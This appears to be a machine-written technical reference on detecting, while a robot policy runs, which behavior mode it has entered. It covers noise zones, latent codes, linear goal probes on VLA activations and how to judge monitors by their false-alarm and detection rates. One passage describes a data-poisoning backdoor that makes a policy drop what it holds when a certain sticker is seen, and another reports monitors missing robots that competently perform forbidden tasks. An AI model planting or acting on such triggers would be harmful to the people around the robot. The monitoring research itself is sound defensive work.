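# Detecting Which Behavior Mode a Robot Policy Has Entered While It Runs

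## What a behavior mode is and what it means to detect one

A robot policy is a learned program that turns camera images, the robot's state and often a written instruction into actions. Many current policies are generative, meaning they sample actions from a learned distribution, so the same input can lead to different behavior. An arm reaching past an obstacle may go around the left side on one run and the right side on the next. It may also go after the wrong object, or miss a grasp and repeat the same motion until time runs out. A behavior mode is a family of action sequences that follow the same strategy, pursue the same goal or fail in the same way. A monitor is a second program that runs alongside the policy and reports which mode the policy has entered, or at least whether something is going wrong. Its output helps determine whether to let the robot continue, stop it, hand control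 to a simpler program or call a person.

Much of the variety comes from the training data. Engineers usually train these policies by behavioral cloning, in which people steer a robot through a task many times and a neural network learns to reproduce the recorded actions. Different people do the same task in different ways, and a generative policy can learn several of these ways.

### How a generative policy acts

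The policy takes in an observation and outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions. The robot executes the first part of the chunk, and then the policy plans again from a new observation. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) writes h for the length of the chunk and k for the number of actions the robot executes before the policy plans again. Two successive chunks therefore both include actions for the same h − k time steps. In *SEAM*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the policy π0.5 on simulated tabletop tasks with h = 50 and k = 10.

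The simplest way to produce a chunk is regression, where the network outputs a single best guess, but this goes wrong when the demonstrations disagree. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) explains that training on squared error pulls the guess toward the mean of the demonstrated actions, while training on absolute error pulls each coordinate toward its median. If some demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and others pass it on the right, a path halfway between them hits the obstacle. Generative policies avoid this by sampling one option.

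A diffusion policy starts from random noise in the shape of a chunk and removes the noise over several steps until a plausible chunk remains. A flow-matching policy also starts from noise, but its network learns a velocity that carries noise to data. Training mixes a demonstrated chunk A with noise ε into (1 − τ)ε + τA, for some τ between 0 and 1, and the network learns to predict A − ε, the direction from the noise to the demonstration. At run time the policy draws fresh noise and follows the predicted direction in a few steps. The standard version adds no further randomness, so for a given observation the starting noise determines the chunk and therefore the mode.

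A latent-variable policy gives the network an extra input, a code, and different codes decode to different chunks. Having such a code doesn't guarantee varied behavior. ACT, a well-known policy of this type, learns a code during training but, according to *Physical AI*, uses one fixed value of it at run time, so it doesn't sample among behaviors.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large policy built on a vision-language model, a network already trained on images and text. *ActionCache* (2026) sorts VLAs by how they produce actions. Autoregressive VLAs output actions as a string of tokens, much as a chatbot outputs words. The other class is diffusion-based VLAs, in which the paper includes the many recent models with flow-matching heads. *ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a very large VLA in which a frozen model with 552 billion parameters encodes the images and the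 instruction, and a smaller flow-matching network turns the result into actions in four steps. On the simulated benchmark LIBERO, it outputs actions in chunks of 16, and the robot executes eight before the next chunk. On another benchmark, RoboCasa, producing a chunk took a median of 216 milliseconds on four high-end graphics processors.

Some VLAs are deterministic at run time. OpenVLA, an older autoregressive model that researchers still study widely, outputs one action at a time. With greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, it gives the same action for the same input. Its behavior can still have distinct modes, because a change in the scene or the instruction can switch it from one to another.

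### Modes as separated sets of actions

Mazza, Datres and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, define a mode exactly. For an observation s, the actions that demonstrators choose all lie inside a finite number of sets, C_1(s), ..., C_K(s), and the smallest distance between any two of the sets, Δ(s), is greater than zero. Each set is one mode. A function g(s, a) assigns each action a to its mode, returning k if a lies in C_k(s) and 0 if a lies in none of the sets. The same definition applies to action chunks, with a whole chunk in place of a single action.

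The number K depends on the observation. In front of an obstacle K may be 2, and once the robot is past it K may be 1, because from there everyone drives to the goal in the same way. A monitor that looks only at the current chunk therefore can't always recover the mode of the run. The definition also doesn't link the sets over time, so C_1 at one moment need not be the continuation of C_1 a moment earlier. Linking them requires a description of whole runs. *ElevateHead* (Yang, 2026) uses such a description. It defines a mode as a family of similar demonstrations, for instance all left detours, and a decision point as a state where the demonstrations split into several modes.

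A monitor must be able to report the value 0, "none of the known modes", because a policy's actions can fall between modes. When Mazza and colleagues trained a surgical robot to grasp tissue in either of two ways, the regression policy averaged the two and never succeeded. A policy that samples its actions can still have this problem, because a sampler maps noise to actions, and a smooth map can't jump from one set to another without crossing the gap between them. Mazza and colleagues prove that the ratio of L to Δ(s) limits the number of modes a policy can produce with more than a given probability, where L bounds how fast the output changes as the noise changes. A policy that covers many distant modes must therefore either change its output very sharply or put some of its samples in the gaps. On two synthetic navigation tasks with 16 modes each, their flow-based policy covered all or nearly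 all of the modes but succeeded in only 47% and 41% of runs.

In practice, robot data contain several modes less often than the attention to the subject would suggest. Mazza and colleagues estimated the average number of modes per state in common simulated benchmarks. Their estimates were between 1.01 and 1.03 for LIBERO, and the highest was 1.23, for a kitchen benchmark. For their tissue-grasping data, the average was 1.47 when they looked 10 actions ahead and 2.27 when they looked 30 ahead, so the count also depends on the length of the chunk. A benchmark with an average near 1 may still contain a few real branch points among many ordinary states. But a good result on it is weak evidence that a monitor can tell strategies apart, because it contains few different strategies.

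### Four kinds of mode

The definition above covers only valid actions from demonstrations. People who monitor robots care about more than that, so this reference uses "mode" more broadly to cover four cases. This wider usage is not standard.

- A harmless strategy, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. Either is fine, and a monitor needs the label mainly to notice a change or to tell a person what the robot is about to do.
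- The goal that the policy pursues, such as putting the bowl on the stove or putting it on the plate. Each may be a competent piece of work, and only one may be what the operator asked for.
- A type of failure. Agia separates erratic behavior, where successive chunks conflict and the robot may hit something, from stalled progress, where the motion is consistent but the task doesn't advance. Erratic behavior calls for a fast alarm, and stalled progress can usually wait a little.
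- A dormant behavior that appears only with a trigger. Someone who tampered with the training data might, for example, have taught a policy to drop whatever it holds when a certain sticker comes into view.

Only harmless strategies fit the sets of Mazza and colleagues without modification. Failures mostly lie outside every set, where g returns 0 for all of them, so distinguishing one failure from another requires additional classes. For goals, which actions are valid depends largely on what the observation s includes. If s includes the instruction to use the plate, actions toward the stove are invalid, even though they may form a distinct cluster. A triggered behavior may be the only thing the policy does once the trigger is present, but it has almost no probability on ordinary inputs, so drawing many samples on those inputs is unlikely to reveal it.

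### Naming a mode and detecting a failure

Mode identification means naming the mode the policy is in. Failure detection means raising an alarm that the current run is failing or will fail, with or without naming the failure. Most published monitors detect failures by computing a single failure score and comparing it with a threshold.

A robot can competently do the wrong thing. In *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, Srivastava and Aqlan (2026) gave OpenVLA prohibitions such as "do not put the bowl on the stove" in a simulated scene that allows ten different tasks. The robot carried out the forbidden task in 95 of 120 rollouts (complete runs of a policy on a task) and completed no task in the other 25. The word "not" had no detectable effect. In 92 matched cases, the robot did the task 76 times when told not to and 81 times when told to.

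Srivastava and Aqlan point out that existing VLA monitors predict whether the instructed task will fail and weren't designed to flag this kind of run. One common failure signal is entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible actions. It flagged only 21% of the forbidden executions, which is roughly what one would expect, since a policy is unlikely to be uncertain when doing a familiar task. The experiment covers one model in one simulated scene, and the model's fine-tuning data contained no negated instructions, so the 79% rate may not carry over to other systems. The gap in monitoring doesn't depend on that rate, because even an accurate score of whether a run is going badly doesn't measure whether the robot is doing what was asked.

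A mode label has the opposite weakness. Knowing that the robot is going left says nothing about whether it will arrive.

### Commitment and switching

In Yang's terms, a policy commits when it keeps one mode until the end of the episode. Human demonstrators generally do this. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) observe in *IntentVLA* that demonstrations differ between episodes but stay consistent within each one. Many VLAs receive only the current image and the instruction, which may not show what option is already under way. In one of the paper's examples, a gripper holding a piece of bread can look the same whether it is about to place the bread in a skillet or return it to a plate. A VLA with only these inputs may sample one continuation now and the other at the next planning step.

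Kang, Kim and colleagues (2026) call this mode switching in *WarmPrior* and show it in a toy problem where half of the demonstrations pass above an obstacle and half pass below. A policy trained with regression drives into the obstacle. A policy trained with flow matching learns both routes but oscillates between them, because nothing in its training ties one sample to the next. Chunking reduces the oscillation within a chunk, but it returns at every boundary between chunks.

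Some arithmetic shows how fast this adds up. Suppose the policy picks mode k with probability p_k each time it plans, independently of its earlier picks. Two neighboring chunks then agree with probability equal to the sum of the p_k², so they differ with probability

1 − Σ p_k².

With two equally likely modes, the chance that two independently sampled chunks come from different modes is 1 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5. With a 90/10 split, it is 1 − (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.18. At 90/10, the chance that ten chunks in a row all stay in one mode is 0.9^10 + 0.1^10, or about 0.35, so nearly two in three ten-chunk runs would contain at least one switch. With a 50/50 split, all ten chunks would stay in one mode in about one run in 500.

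Real policies should usually do better than this, because the observation changes as the robot moves. When an arm is well to the left of an obstacle, the image makes going left the obvious continuation, so the policy gives it a higher probability. The independent case describes the period before the observation favors one side, which is also when a monitor has the least evidence to use.

A policy can switch modes more than once in an episode. In a simulated task with two routes and widely varied starting positions, Yang counted an average of 1.38 route switches per episode with a policy that planned again at every step. Changing the rule for committing cut this to 0.35, and success on the task rose from 74% to 91%. Zhan and colleagues found that π0.5's motion was about twice as jerky at chunk boundaries as inside chunks (0.195 against 0.094). Switching may explain this, but smaller mismatches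 between chunks would also produce it.

A policy sometimes needs to switch modes. When Yang blocked the chosen route with a wall that was absent from training, getting around it required a change of mode, and every policy that sampled its route, including the one built to commit to a route, succeeded in only 33% to 48% of episodes. Consistency may also matter less on standard tasks than the toy problem suggests. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) reports that on a set of LIBERO tasks, policies without the consistency that chunks provide did as well as chunked policies or better. This isn't very surprising, because LIBERO contains few modes. A mode change alone is therefore a poor reason for a monitor to stop the robot, though it does justify a closer check.

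### The online problem and its measures

A monitor has to work online, so at each step it must output a mode label or an alarm using only the history so far (observations, actions and perhaps the policy's internal activations). Agia defines a failure detector as a function that takes the run up to time t and returns "ok" or "failure". A mode identifier instead returns one of several mode labels or "none of these". Classifying a finished recording is much easier, so accuracy on complete rollouts is weak evidence of what a monitor could have reported halfway through.

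The detection rate is the share of bad rollouts on which the monitor raises an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of normal rollouts on which it does. Neither rate is very informative without the other. Srivastava and Aqlan also tested a goal probe, a small model trained to read the current goal from the policy's internal activations. Under the prohibitions, it flagged all 95 forbidden executions, a detection rate of 100%, but it also flagged all 25 runs in which the robot did nothing forbidden, a false-alarm rate of 100%.

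Some studies count false alarms per frame, which makes a monitor look far more reliable than it is over a whole run. A monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate per frame would raise at least one false alarm in 63% of normal 100-frame runs if errors on different frames were independent. Errors on neighboring frames tend to occur together, so the actual share of runs with a false alarm is usually lower, but it can still be many times 1%.

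Both rates depend on the alarm threshold, which engineers calibrate on held-out runs. AUROC, which doesn't require choosing a threshold, is the probability that the monitor scores a random bad case above a random good one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It can mislead when a test mixes easy and hard tasks. In another experiment, Srivastava and Aqlan changed the instruction mid-run and tested which monitors could detect that the robot had not followed the change. A baseline that used only the pair of tasks and the time of the change reached an AUROC of 0.96 because it had learned which pairs usually go wrong. When AUROC was measured within single pairs, the baseline fell to 0.76, while the goal probe fell from 0.94 to 0.88.

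These numbers don't show whether the alarm came in time. Agia counts a detection if the alarm comes at any step of a failing run, and reports the time of the first alarm separately. Lead time is the time between the alarm and the failure it predicts, and it has to be longer than the response takes. The moment of failure is clear when a robot drops a cup, but often unclear when it stalls. If it is unclear, the lead time depends on when the experimenters chose to end the run.

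## Reading the mode from the policy's own random choices

The earliest evidence about a mode is the random draw that selects it, either a latent code or starting noise. A monitor with a map from draws to modes for a given observation could identify the mode before the robot moves. Whether this works depends on how much information the draw contains about the mode and how simple the map is.

### Latent codes

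During training, a latent-variable policy uses an encoder network to compress the demonstrated action into a code. A decoder then turns the observation and the code into a chunk. At run time there is no demonstrated action to encode, so the policy draws the code from a prior, a distribution that depends at most on the observation.

In *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, the source of the definition of a mode given earlier, Datres and colleagues prove how much the code has to contain. Write I(A; Z | S) for the information that the code Z carries about the action A beyond what the observation S already reveals. The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. If K modes are equally likely and the decoder always reproduces the demonstrated one, then

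I(A; Z | S) ≥ log K.

The mode is a function of the action, so the code can't carry more information about the mode than about the action. The decoder learns about the demonstrated action only through the code, so its output can't reveal more about the mode than the code does. Recovering one of K equally likely labels without error takes log K nats, which is 0.69 for two modes and 2.77 for sixteen. If the decoder may miss the demonstrated mode with probability ρ, the requirement falls to

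log K − H_b(ρ) − ρ log(K − 1),

where H_b(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability ρ. With a 10% error rate, two modes need 0.37 nats and four modes need 0.95.

Training often works against this requirement. The usual loss is the reconstruction error plus β times a penalty for how far the encoder's codes for each action stray from the prior. Designers add this penalty so that the codes drawn at run time resemble the ones the decoder saw in training. Averaged over the data, the penalty equals I(A; Z | S) plus a term for the overall mismatch between codes and prior, so each nat of information the code holds about the action adds β to the loss. A policy that ignores the code can bring the penalty to zero, leaving some reconstruction error C. The optimal loss can't exceed C, so I(A; Z | S) is at most C/β. If C/β is less than the information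 needed to distinguish the modes, no optimal solution keeps them separate in the code.

In practice the modes disappear well before that point. On a synthetic navigation task with two routes, the bound rules out 90% accurate mode recovery only for β above 1.25. Datres and colleagues found that the decoder missed the demonstrated route in 5% of cases at β = 0.1, in 31% at β = 0.31 and in 50% at β = 0.62, which is no better than guessing. With four routes, the code had lost all information about the route at β = 0.04, although the bound allowed values up to 0.365. Datres and colleagues conclude that ACT's default of β = 10 probably produces policies with a single mode. The threshold depends on the task and the scale of the reconstruction error, so a designer should check it for each policy.

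A less strict penalty compares only the overall distribution of codes with the prior. It can preserve the modes, but the prior may then produce codes that don't decode to valid paths. For one policy of this kind, averaged over four synthetic tasks, 72% of codes from the encoder decoded to valid paths, compared with only 57% of codes from the prior. With the stricter penalty, the figures were 65% and 61%. Some codes therefore belong to none of the known modes.

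### Zones in the starting noise

A flow-matching policy has no encoder, and its only random input is the starting noise. *MARS Policy* (Jia, An and colleagues, 2026) points out that flow matching can produce several modes only because this start is random. The network learns its velocities by minimizing a squared error, which averages over the demonstrations as regression does, but different starting points still follow different paths.

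Ma, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MOSS*, show how the modes divide up the noise. For an observation o, let Φ_o be the map from starting noise to finished chunk. Divide the space of chunks into separate regions A_1, ..., A_K, one for each mode, with borders that have zero probability. The noise zone of mode k, written Z_k, is the set of all starting noises that Φ_o sends into A_k. If Φ_o is continuous and reproduces the target distribution of actions exactly, then the zones don't overlap, and

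probability of drawing noise from Z_k = probability of mode k.

If 70% of the demonstrations from some state go left, then a random starting noise has a 70% chance of leading left, assuming the map from noise to chunks reproduces the distribution of demonstrations exactly. Each starting noise gives one chunk, and a chunk can't lie in two separate regions, so no starting noise leads both left and right.

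The theorem doesn't guarantee that the zones have a simple shape, but *MOSS* also shows that, under some smoothness conditions, every starting noise has a neighborhood that leads to the same mode. The neighborhood is larger when the resulting chunk lies farther from the border between modes. Its guaranteed radius shrinks exponentially with a constant that measures how strongly the flow stretches space, so it may be tiny. The zones also depend on the observation. When the robot moves, Φ_o changes, and so do the borders.

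A trained policy only approximates the ideal map. For noise z, let η(z) be the distance between the chunk the policy produces and the ideal chunk, and let γ(z) be the distance from the ideal chunk to the nearest border. If η(z) < γ(z), the policy still produces the ideal mode; otherwise it may not. Scarce demonstrations, rare modes and limited network capacity all increase η. Computing the flow in only a few steps also increases it, because each step follows a straight line where the true path may curve. A larger η widens the band of unreliable noise around each border.

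The blurring appears only in comparison with the ideal zones or some simple rule. The trained policy is still deterministic, so each starting noise gives exactly one action chunk. A monitor that runs the policy to the end can read the mode from that chunk, but then it is monitoring proposed actions. Reading the noise alone is useful only if a rule that takes little compute is accurate enough.

Suppose one coordinate of the noise has a standard normal distribution and its sign sets the mode. The probability that it falls within 0.1 of zero, the border between the modes, is about 8%. If errors in the policy can shift the border by up to 0.1, the sign is unreliable for these draws. Over ten chunks with independent draws, the chance of at least one such draw is 56%. The problem is worse for rare modes. With a 90/10 split, the border is at 1.28, and about 16% of the draws for the rare mode lie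 within 0.1 of it, compared with 2% for the common mode.

Noise draws near a border may also lead to no valid mode. Datres and colleagues tested points on straight lines between noise draws that produced different valid routes. Roughly half of these points gave invalid paths on their two tasks with 16 routes, but almost none did on the tasks with two and four routes. The zones in *MOSS* cover every possible chunk, so a monitor that used them directly would label these invalid paths as routes.

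Ma and colleagues measured how much an ordinary flow-matching policy's noise indicates about its route in a navigation task with four routes through a wall. They ran the policy 1,000 times and recorded the vertical component of the noise used to generate the first chunk of eight actions. In the 939 successful runs, the average noise rose steadily from −0.30 for the lowest route to 0.29 for the highest. The average of eight independent standard normal values has a standard deviation of 0.35, so the noise averages overlap considerably even between the lowest and highest routes. They then centered the noise on each route's average and ran the policy 100 times per setting.

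| Target route | Share of successful runs with ordinary noise | Share of runs with noise centered on the target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 20% | 62% |
| 2 | 26% | 29% |
| 3 | 28% | 34% |
| 4 (highest) | 26% | 56% |

Shifting the noise helped substantially for the outer routes but hardly at all for the inner ones. When the noise was centered on route 2, the robot took route 1 in 52% of runs. An ordinary policy's noise contains information about the mode, but a rule based on the average noise would often mislabel it.

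### Estimating whether there is a choice to read

A mode label only matters where the policy has more than one option. Jia and colleagues observe that robot tasks need several modes mainly at junctions, while most other phases are close to deterministic. Ma and colleagues estimate this from labeled demonstrations. For each moment in the training data, they find 20 similar moments, judged by recent observations and actions, and compare the action chunks that followed. Let V_B be the variance between modes, meaning how far each mode's average chunk lies from the overall average, and V_W the variance within modes. The strength of multimodality is

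r = V_B / (V_B + β V_W + δ),

where β here weights the within-mode variance and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

Suppose a policy has two equally common modes, a single action coordinate and a standard deviation of 0.1 within each mode, so that V_W = 0.01. With β = 1 and δ ignored, average actions of −1 and 1 give V_B = 1 and r = 0.99, while average actions of −0.05 and 0.05 give V_B = 0.0025 and r = 0.2. Including the within-mode variance in the denominator keeps noise in the demonstrations from being mistaken for a choice between modes. A small network then learns to predict r from the last eight observations and actions, so the estimate is available while the robot runs.

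In Ma and colleagues' tests, the predicted strength peaked near the states where the demonstrated strategies diverged and fell once the robot was past them. A monitor could use such an estimate to decide when to attend to a label. The estimate doesn't identify the mode, and Ma and colleagues evaluated it only as part of their steering method.

### Steering by the noise

MOSS builds the zones into training by giving each labeled mode its own normal distribution of starting noise. It trains one flow network for all the modes, without giving the network the mode label. The centers of the distributions lie along the directions in which the modes' average chunks differ, and the estimated strength r controls the distance between the centers. At full strength, the target distance is five standard deviations, which would put only about 0.6% of draws on the wrong side of the midpoint between two modes.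 When the strength is near zero, the centers merge and the noise no longer identifies the mode.

The main measure is the guidance rate, the share of runs that both succeed and follow the requested mode. MOSS scored 86% to 100% on four simulated tasks with two modes each, with 50 runs per mode. A comparison policy that received the mode label as an ordinary network input did nearly as well, and slightly better on one task. On three real tasks, with 20 runs per mode, MOSS averaged 84% and the comparison policy 41%. Some requests had little effect on the comparison policy. For instance, when asked to open the upper of two drawers, it never did so successfully, although it opened a drawer in 85% of those runs.

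An ablation in the same paper resembles the sign example above. The researchers trained a version that split a single normal distribution by the sign of one projection, without moving the centers apart. Its guidance rate was 50% to 80% on three simulated tasks, compared with 96% to 100% for the full method. One likely reason is that the two halves meet at zero, where the noise is densest.

These results show that starting noise can reliably encode the mode when the policy is trained for it, but they don't test a monitor. In steering, the designer picks the mode and then checks whether the robot follows it. A monitor has to label the mode from an ordinary random draw, and it should detect when the robot departs from that label. The *MOSS* experiments didn't measure the accuracy of such labels, the false-alarm rate or the lead time.

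The real-robot results suggest that a label from the noise would mainly miss failed runs. MOSS succeeded in about 85% of runs and succeeded in the requested mode in about 84%, so hardly any successful runs were in the wrong mode. A monitor that reported the requested mode would have been right about almost every successful run but would have given no warning of the roughly 15% that failed.

### From one chunk to the next

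A label read from the noise is valid only until the policy plans again, because an ordinary policy then draws new noise. In *Execution-Aligned Progressive Noise for Consistent Asynchronous Replanning in Generative Robot Policies*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often the mode changes at this point, using a simulated task in which a robot arm passes a series of obstacles. Their mode switch rate is the share of neighboring chunk pairs that take different ways past the same obstacle. They don't count pairs they couldn't classify or ordinary transitions from one obstacle to the next.

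With independent noise for every chunk, the rate was 3.97%. The EAPN method reduced it to 3.17%, and success rose from 351 to 379 of 480 runs. EAPN keeps part of the noise from one chunk to the next and shifts it by the number of actions the robot has executed, so the noise for a given moment stays similar when the policy plans that moment again. It also feeds the earlier noise to the network as an extra input, so the improvement isn't due to correlated noise alone.

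Both rates are far below the 50% expected from independent choices between two equally likely modes, but switches still add up over a run. If a run contained 20 countable pairs and switches were independent, at least one switch would occur in 56% of runs at a rate of 3.97% per pair, and in 47% of runs at 3.17%.

The same paper reports a way to recover the noise from actions. A flow is a path from noise to a chunk, so following it backward from the chunk gives an estimate of the noise. Wu and colleagues did this for π0.5, which was trained with independent noise. The recovered noise had an average cosine similarity of 0.77 within an episode and 0.04 between episodes, where 1 means the same direction. Some similarity within an episode is unsurprising because neighboring chunks share many actions. In principle, a monitor with access only to the actions could use this method, but Wu and colleagues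 didn't test whether the recovered noise identifies a mode.

*Conditional Trajectory Peaks* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calls the result of switching modes between chunks "cross-chunk mode stitching", because the robot joins pieces of different routes that are each feasible alone. The paper's policy, CTP, outputs several candidate chunks at once, each with a probability. The chosen candidate's number isn't a reliable mode label, because candidate 2 may go left at one planning step and right at the next.

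CTP therefore matches candidates by their shape. It compares the unexecuted part of each old candidate with the start of each new one and carries its belief about the current behavior over to the new candidates that fit best. It then multiplies this belief by the policy's new probabilities. Suppose the matching gives 0.9 to a left route and 0.1 to a right route, while the policy now gives 0.4 to the left and 0.6 to the right. The products are 0.36 and 0.06, so the updated belief in the left route is 0.36/0.42, or 86%. If the new evidence is much stronger, or if no candidate matches well, CTP drops the history and follows the current probabilities.

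On Push-T, a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block into place, carrying the belief forward raised the score from 85.67% to 91.40% with the same network weights. Of the methods here, this comes closest to an online mode identifier because it maintains a running probability for each candidate behavior. However, the candidates are unnamed, and the study measured only task performance.

### When the draw doesn't contain the mode

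MOSS needs a fixed list of modes before training and a label for every demonstration. A strategy missing from the list or an unexpected type of failure has no noise distribution of its own.

Many standard tasks also have few modes to detect. Datres and colleagues estimated 1.0 to 1.2 modes per state in common simulated benchmarks. Their method collects similar robot states, models the action chunks that followed, and counts the separate peaks. On their synthetic tasks it recovered the true numbers almost exactly, estimating 15.97 and 15.92 modes for the two tasks with 16. On the simulated robot benchmarks, regression policies stayed competitive with generative ones, which fits the low estimates. If a state has one mode, that mode's zone covers all of the noise, so the draw reveals nothing about strategy.

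Push-T is puzzling because its estimate is below 1.1, yet CTP still gained almost six points there. A few branching states may strongly affect the score, or carrying the belief forward may mainly make the motion more consistent within a single mode. The published ablation doesn't separate these explanations.

The random draw is also uninformative when the observation or the instruction determines the mode. If a changed scene makes the policy reach for the wrong object regardless of the noise, a monitor that uses only the noise can't detect the error. OpenVLA with greedy decoding is the extreme case because it makes no random draw.

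## Reading the current goal from internal activations

Even a policy that makes no random draw has to turn the instruction into actions, so a monitor with access to the network's internals can look for the goal there. As a VLA processes its input, every layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for each token (a fragment of text or a patch of the image). OpenVLA has 32 layers, each producing 4,096 activations per token. A probe takes these activations as input.

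### How a linear probe works

A linear probe scores each possible goal by taking a weighted sum of the policy's activations. Researchers keep the probe this simple because a large network might work out the goal itself from other information in the activations. A weighted sum can only pick up information that is already in an accessible form, so a successful probe is evidence that the policy itself represents the goal.

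Srivastava and Aqlan built their goal probe for OpenVLA in four steps.

1. They ran the policy on ordinary tasks and recorded one layer's activations at every time step. They took them at the last token of the prompt, from which OpenVLA produces the first part of its action.
2. They labeled every step of a rollout with the goal that the robot eventually reached, or with "none" if it reached no goal.
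3. They reduced the 4,096 activations to the 256 directions along which the data vary most and fitted a logistic regression. It gives goal k the score w_k · h + b_k, where h is the reduced vector, and converts the scores into probabilities p(k | h) that sum to 1. A penalty on large weights, called regularization, limits overfitting.
4. At run time, the monitor computes these probabilities again at each step.

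The monitor then compares the probabilities with the instruction. "Do c" allows only goal c, while "do not do f" allows everything except f, including doing nothing. The score is

s = log p(most likely forbidden goal) − log p(most likely allowed goal).

Suppose the operator asked for the bowl on the plate, and the probe gives the stove a probability of 0.6 and the plate 0.2. Then s = log(0.6/0.2), or about 1.1. A positive score means the probe rates some forbidden goal as more likely than every allowed one. The monitor uses the lowest score of the last ten steps so that a single odd frame can't raise an alarm. It raises an alarm when this minimum exceeds a threshold calibrated on rollouts in which the robot complied.

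The labels are somewhat crude because every step of a rollout gets the same one, even if the robot changed course partway through. The probe therefore learns to predict where the rollout ends up, which may differ from the policy's goal at a given step.

### Ten goals in one scene

In most benchmarks, a probe could guess the goal from the objects on the table. Srivastava and Aqlan avoided this by using LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten simulated tasks that share one scene, so the tasks initially differ only in their instructions. The simulator checked all ten goal conditions at every step. The first condition to hold for five steps in a row, or until the episode ended, counted as the executed goal, and a rollout that met none counted as a stall.

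The training data came from 352 ordinary rollouts, of which 78% succeeded. All 79 failures were stalls, so the robot never completed a goal other than the instructed one. A probe trained on these data therefore cannot learn to distinguish the instructed goal from the goal the robot carries out.

The prohibitions described earlier exposed this problem, because the probe flagged all 120 rollouts, including the 25 in which the robot stalled. A rule that looks for the word "not" in the instruction would have done equally well. On held-out frames, the probe's probability for task X stayed at or above 0.73 through layer 28 whether the instruction was "X", "please X" or "not X". The network's activations still carried information about the word "not", but it didn't suppress the goal read-out. A separate linear detector distinguished "not" from equally short neutral words with a balanced accuracy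 of 100% at layer 4 and 76% at layer 28 (chance is 50%).

Those 25 stalls count as false alarms, but the robot may have been trying and failing to do the forbidden task, in which case the probe identified the goal correctly. The labels record only completed goals, so they can't show whether this happened.

### When the instruction changes mid-run

Changing the instruction during a rollout is a better test, because the robot may not follow the new instruction. Srivastava and Aqlan did this in 285 rollouts, using six pairs of tasks and switching in both directions within each pair. The robot followed the new instruction in 35% of rollouts, stalled in 163 and completed a wrong goal in 23. Each monitor had 60 steps after the change to distinguish rollouts in which the robot followed the new instruction from those in which it didn't.

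The comparison included two failure detectors, action entropy (described earlier) and a success probe, which predicts from layer-32 activations whether the task will succeed. Another baseline combined image features from DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network, with a list of the words in the current instruction, and used no OpenVLA activations. The within-pair figures below again compare only rollouts of the same two tasks in the same order.

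| Monitor | Within-pair AUROC | AUROC on wrong-goal rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Goal probe, layer 32 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| External image-and-text probe | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Probe on true object positions (simulator only) | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| Task pair and time of change only | 0.76 | not reported |
| Success probe | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Goal probe, layer 4 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Action entropy | 0.59 | 0.67 |

The goal probe outperformed the failure detectors, beating the success probe by 0.13 (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.25). At the chosen threshold, it flagged 88% of the rollouts that ignored the change, compared with 46% for the success probe. The goal probe also flagged 13% of the rollouts that followed the change.

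The internal probe's advantage over the external probe was 0.02, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.06, so access to OpenVLA's internals brought no detectable benefit. Comparing a goal estimate with the current instruction seems to be what helped, and an outside observer can also do this. The internal probe's advantage over the baseline that used only the task pair and the time of the change is also uncertain, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.26.

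The wrong-goal column matters most for catching a robot that competently does the wrong thing, but it rests on only 17 rollouts. The other six ended too soon after the change to score. Most of the non-compliant rollouts were stalls, so the within-pair figures mainly measure how well a monitor detects that the robot is not doing the new task. The study also covers only one model in one simulated scene, with harmless tasks standing in for dangerous ones. It supports testing goal monitoring elsewhere, but it isn't enough to set an error rate for a real robot.

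### Where the goal sits in the network

A probe finds information correlated with the goal, and activation patching tests whether the policy uses that information. The experimenter runs the policy twice on the same camera frame, once with instruction c and once with instruction d. They then repeat the first run but overwrite some of its activations with those from the second. If the action changes to the one for d, the overwritten activations carried the goal information that the policy used to choose its action.

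Let LD measure how strongly the model prefers the first action token for d over the one for c. The effect of a patch is

ρ = (LD − LD_c) / (LD_d − LD_c),

where LD_c and LD_d come from the two unpatched runs. A value of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it had the same effect as changing the instruction.

Srivastava and Aqlan patched 159 frames and found that the goal information moves abruptly between layers 12 and 16, from the instruction tokens to the last prompt token, where the action begins. Patching the instruction tokens gave a median ρ of 0.94 at layer 8 and 0.69 at layer 12, but only 0.18 from layer 16 onward. Patching the last prompt token gave 0.04 at layer 8 and 0.77 from layer 16 onward.

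Patching OpenVLA's last prompt token at layer 16 did not redirect the robot in any of 18 complete rollouts. The patch moved the first component of the action 95% of the way to the other task but moved each of the other five measured components by at most 4%. OpenVLA produces its action one token at a time, and the later action tokens can still draw on the instruction tokens, which the patch left unchanged. A probe at the last prompt token can therefore read the goal accurately from activations that control only a small part of the movement.

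Editing activations changed the robot's task when the edits reached everything the action depended on. Adding a fixed vector to the instruction tokens at layer 8 made the robot do the other task in 12 of 18 rollouts. The vector was the average difference between activations under the two instructions, computed from other episodes. At layer 24, a patch that also overwrote every action token redirected 15 of 18 rollouts. Fixed vectors and one-time patches at layers 12 to 20 redirected none of 158. Each method was tested on a small sample, and 0 out of 18 is compatible with a true success rate as high as 18%.

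### Readable does not mean used

π0.5 shows a similar gap. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, told it "do not" followed by a task, and it completed that task in 29 of 30 rollouts. Yet in each of the five VLAs they studied, a linear probe on the late layers identified the type of prompt (correct, empty, negated and so on) with over 99% accuracy.

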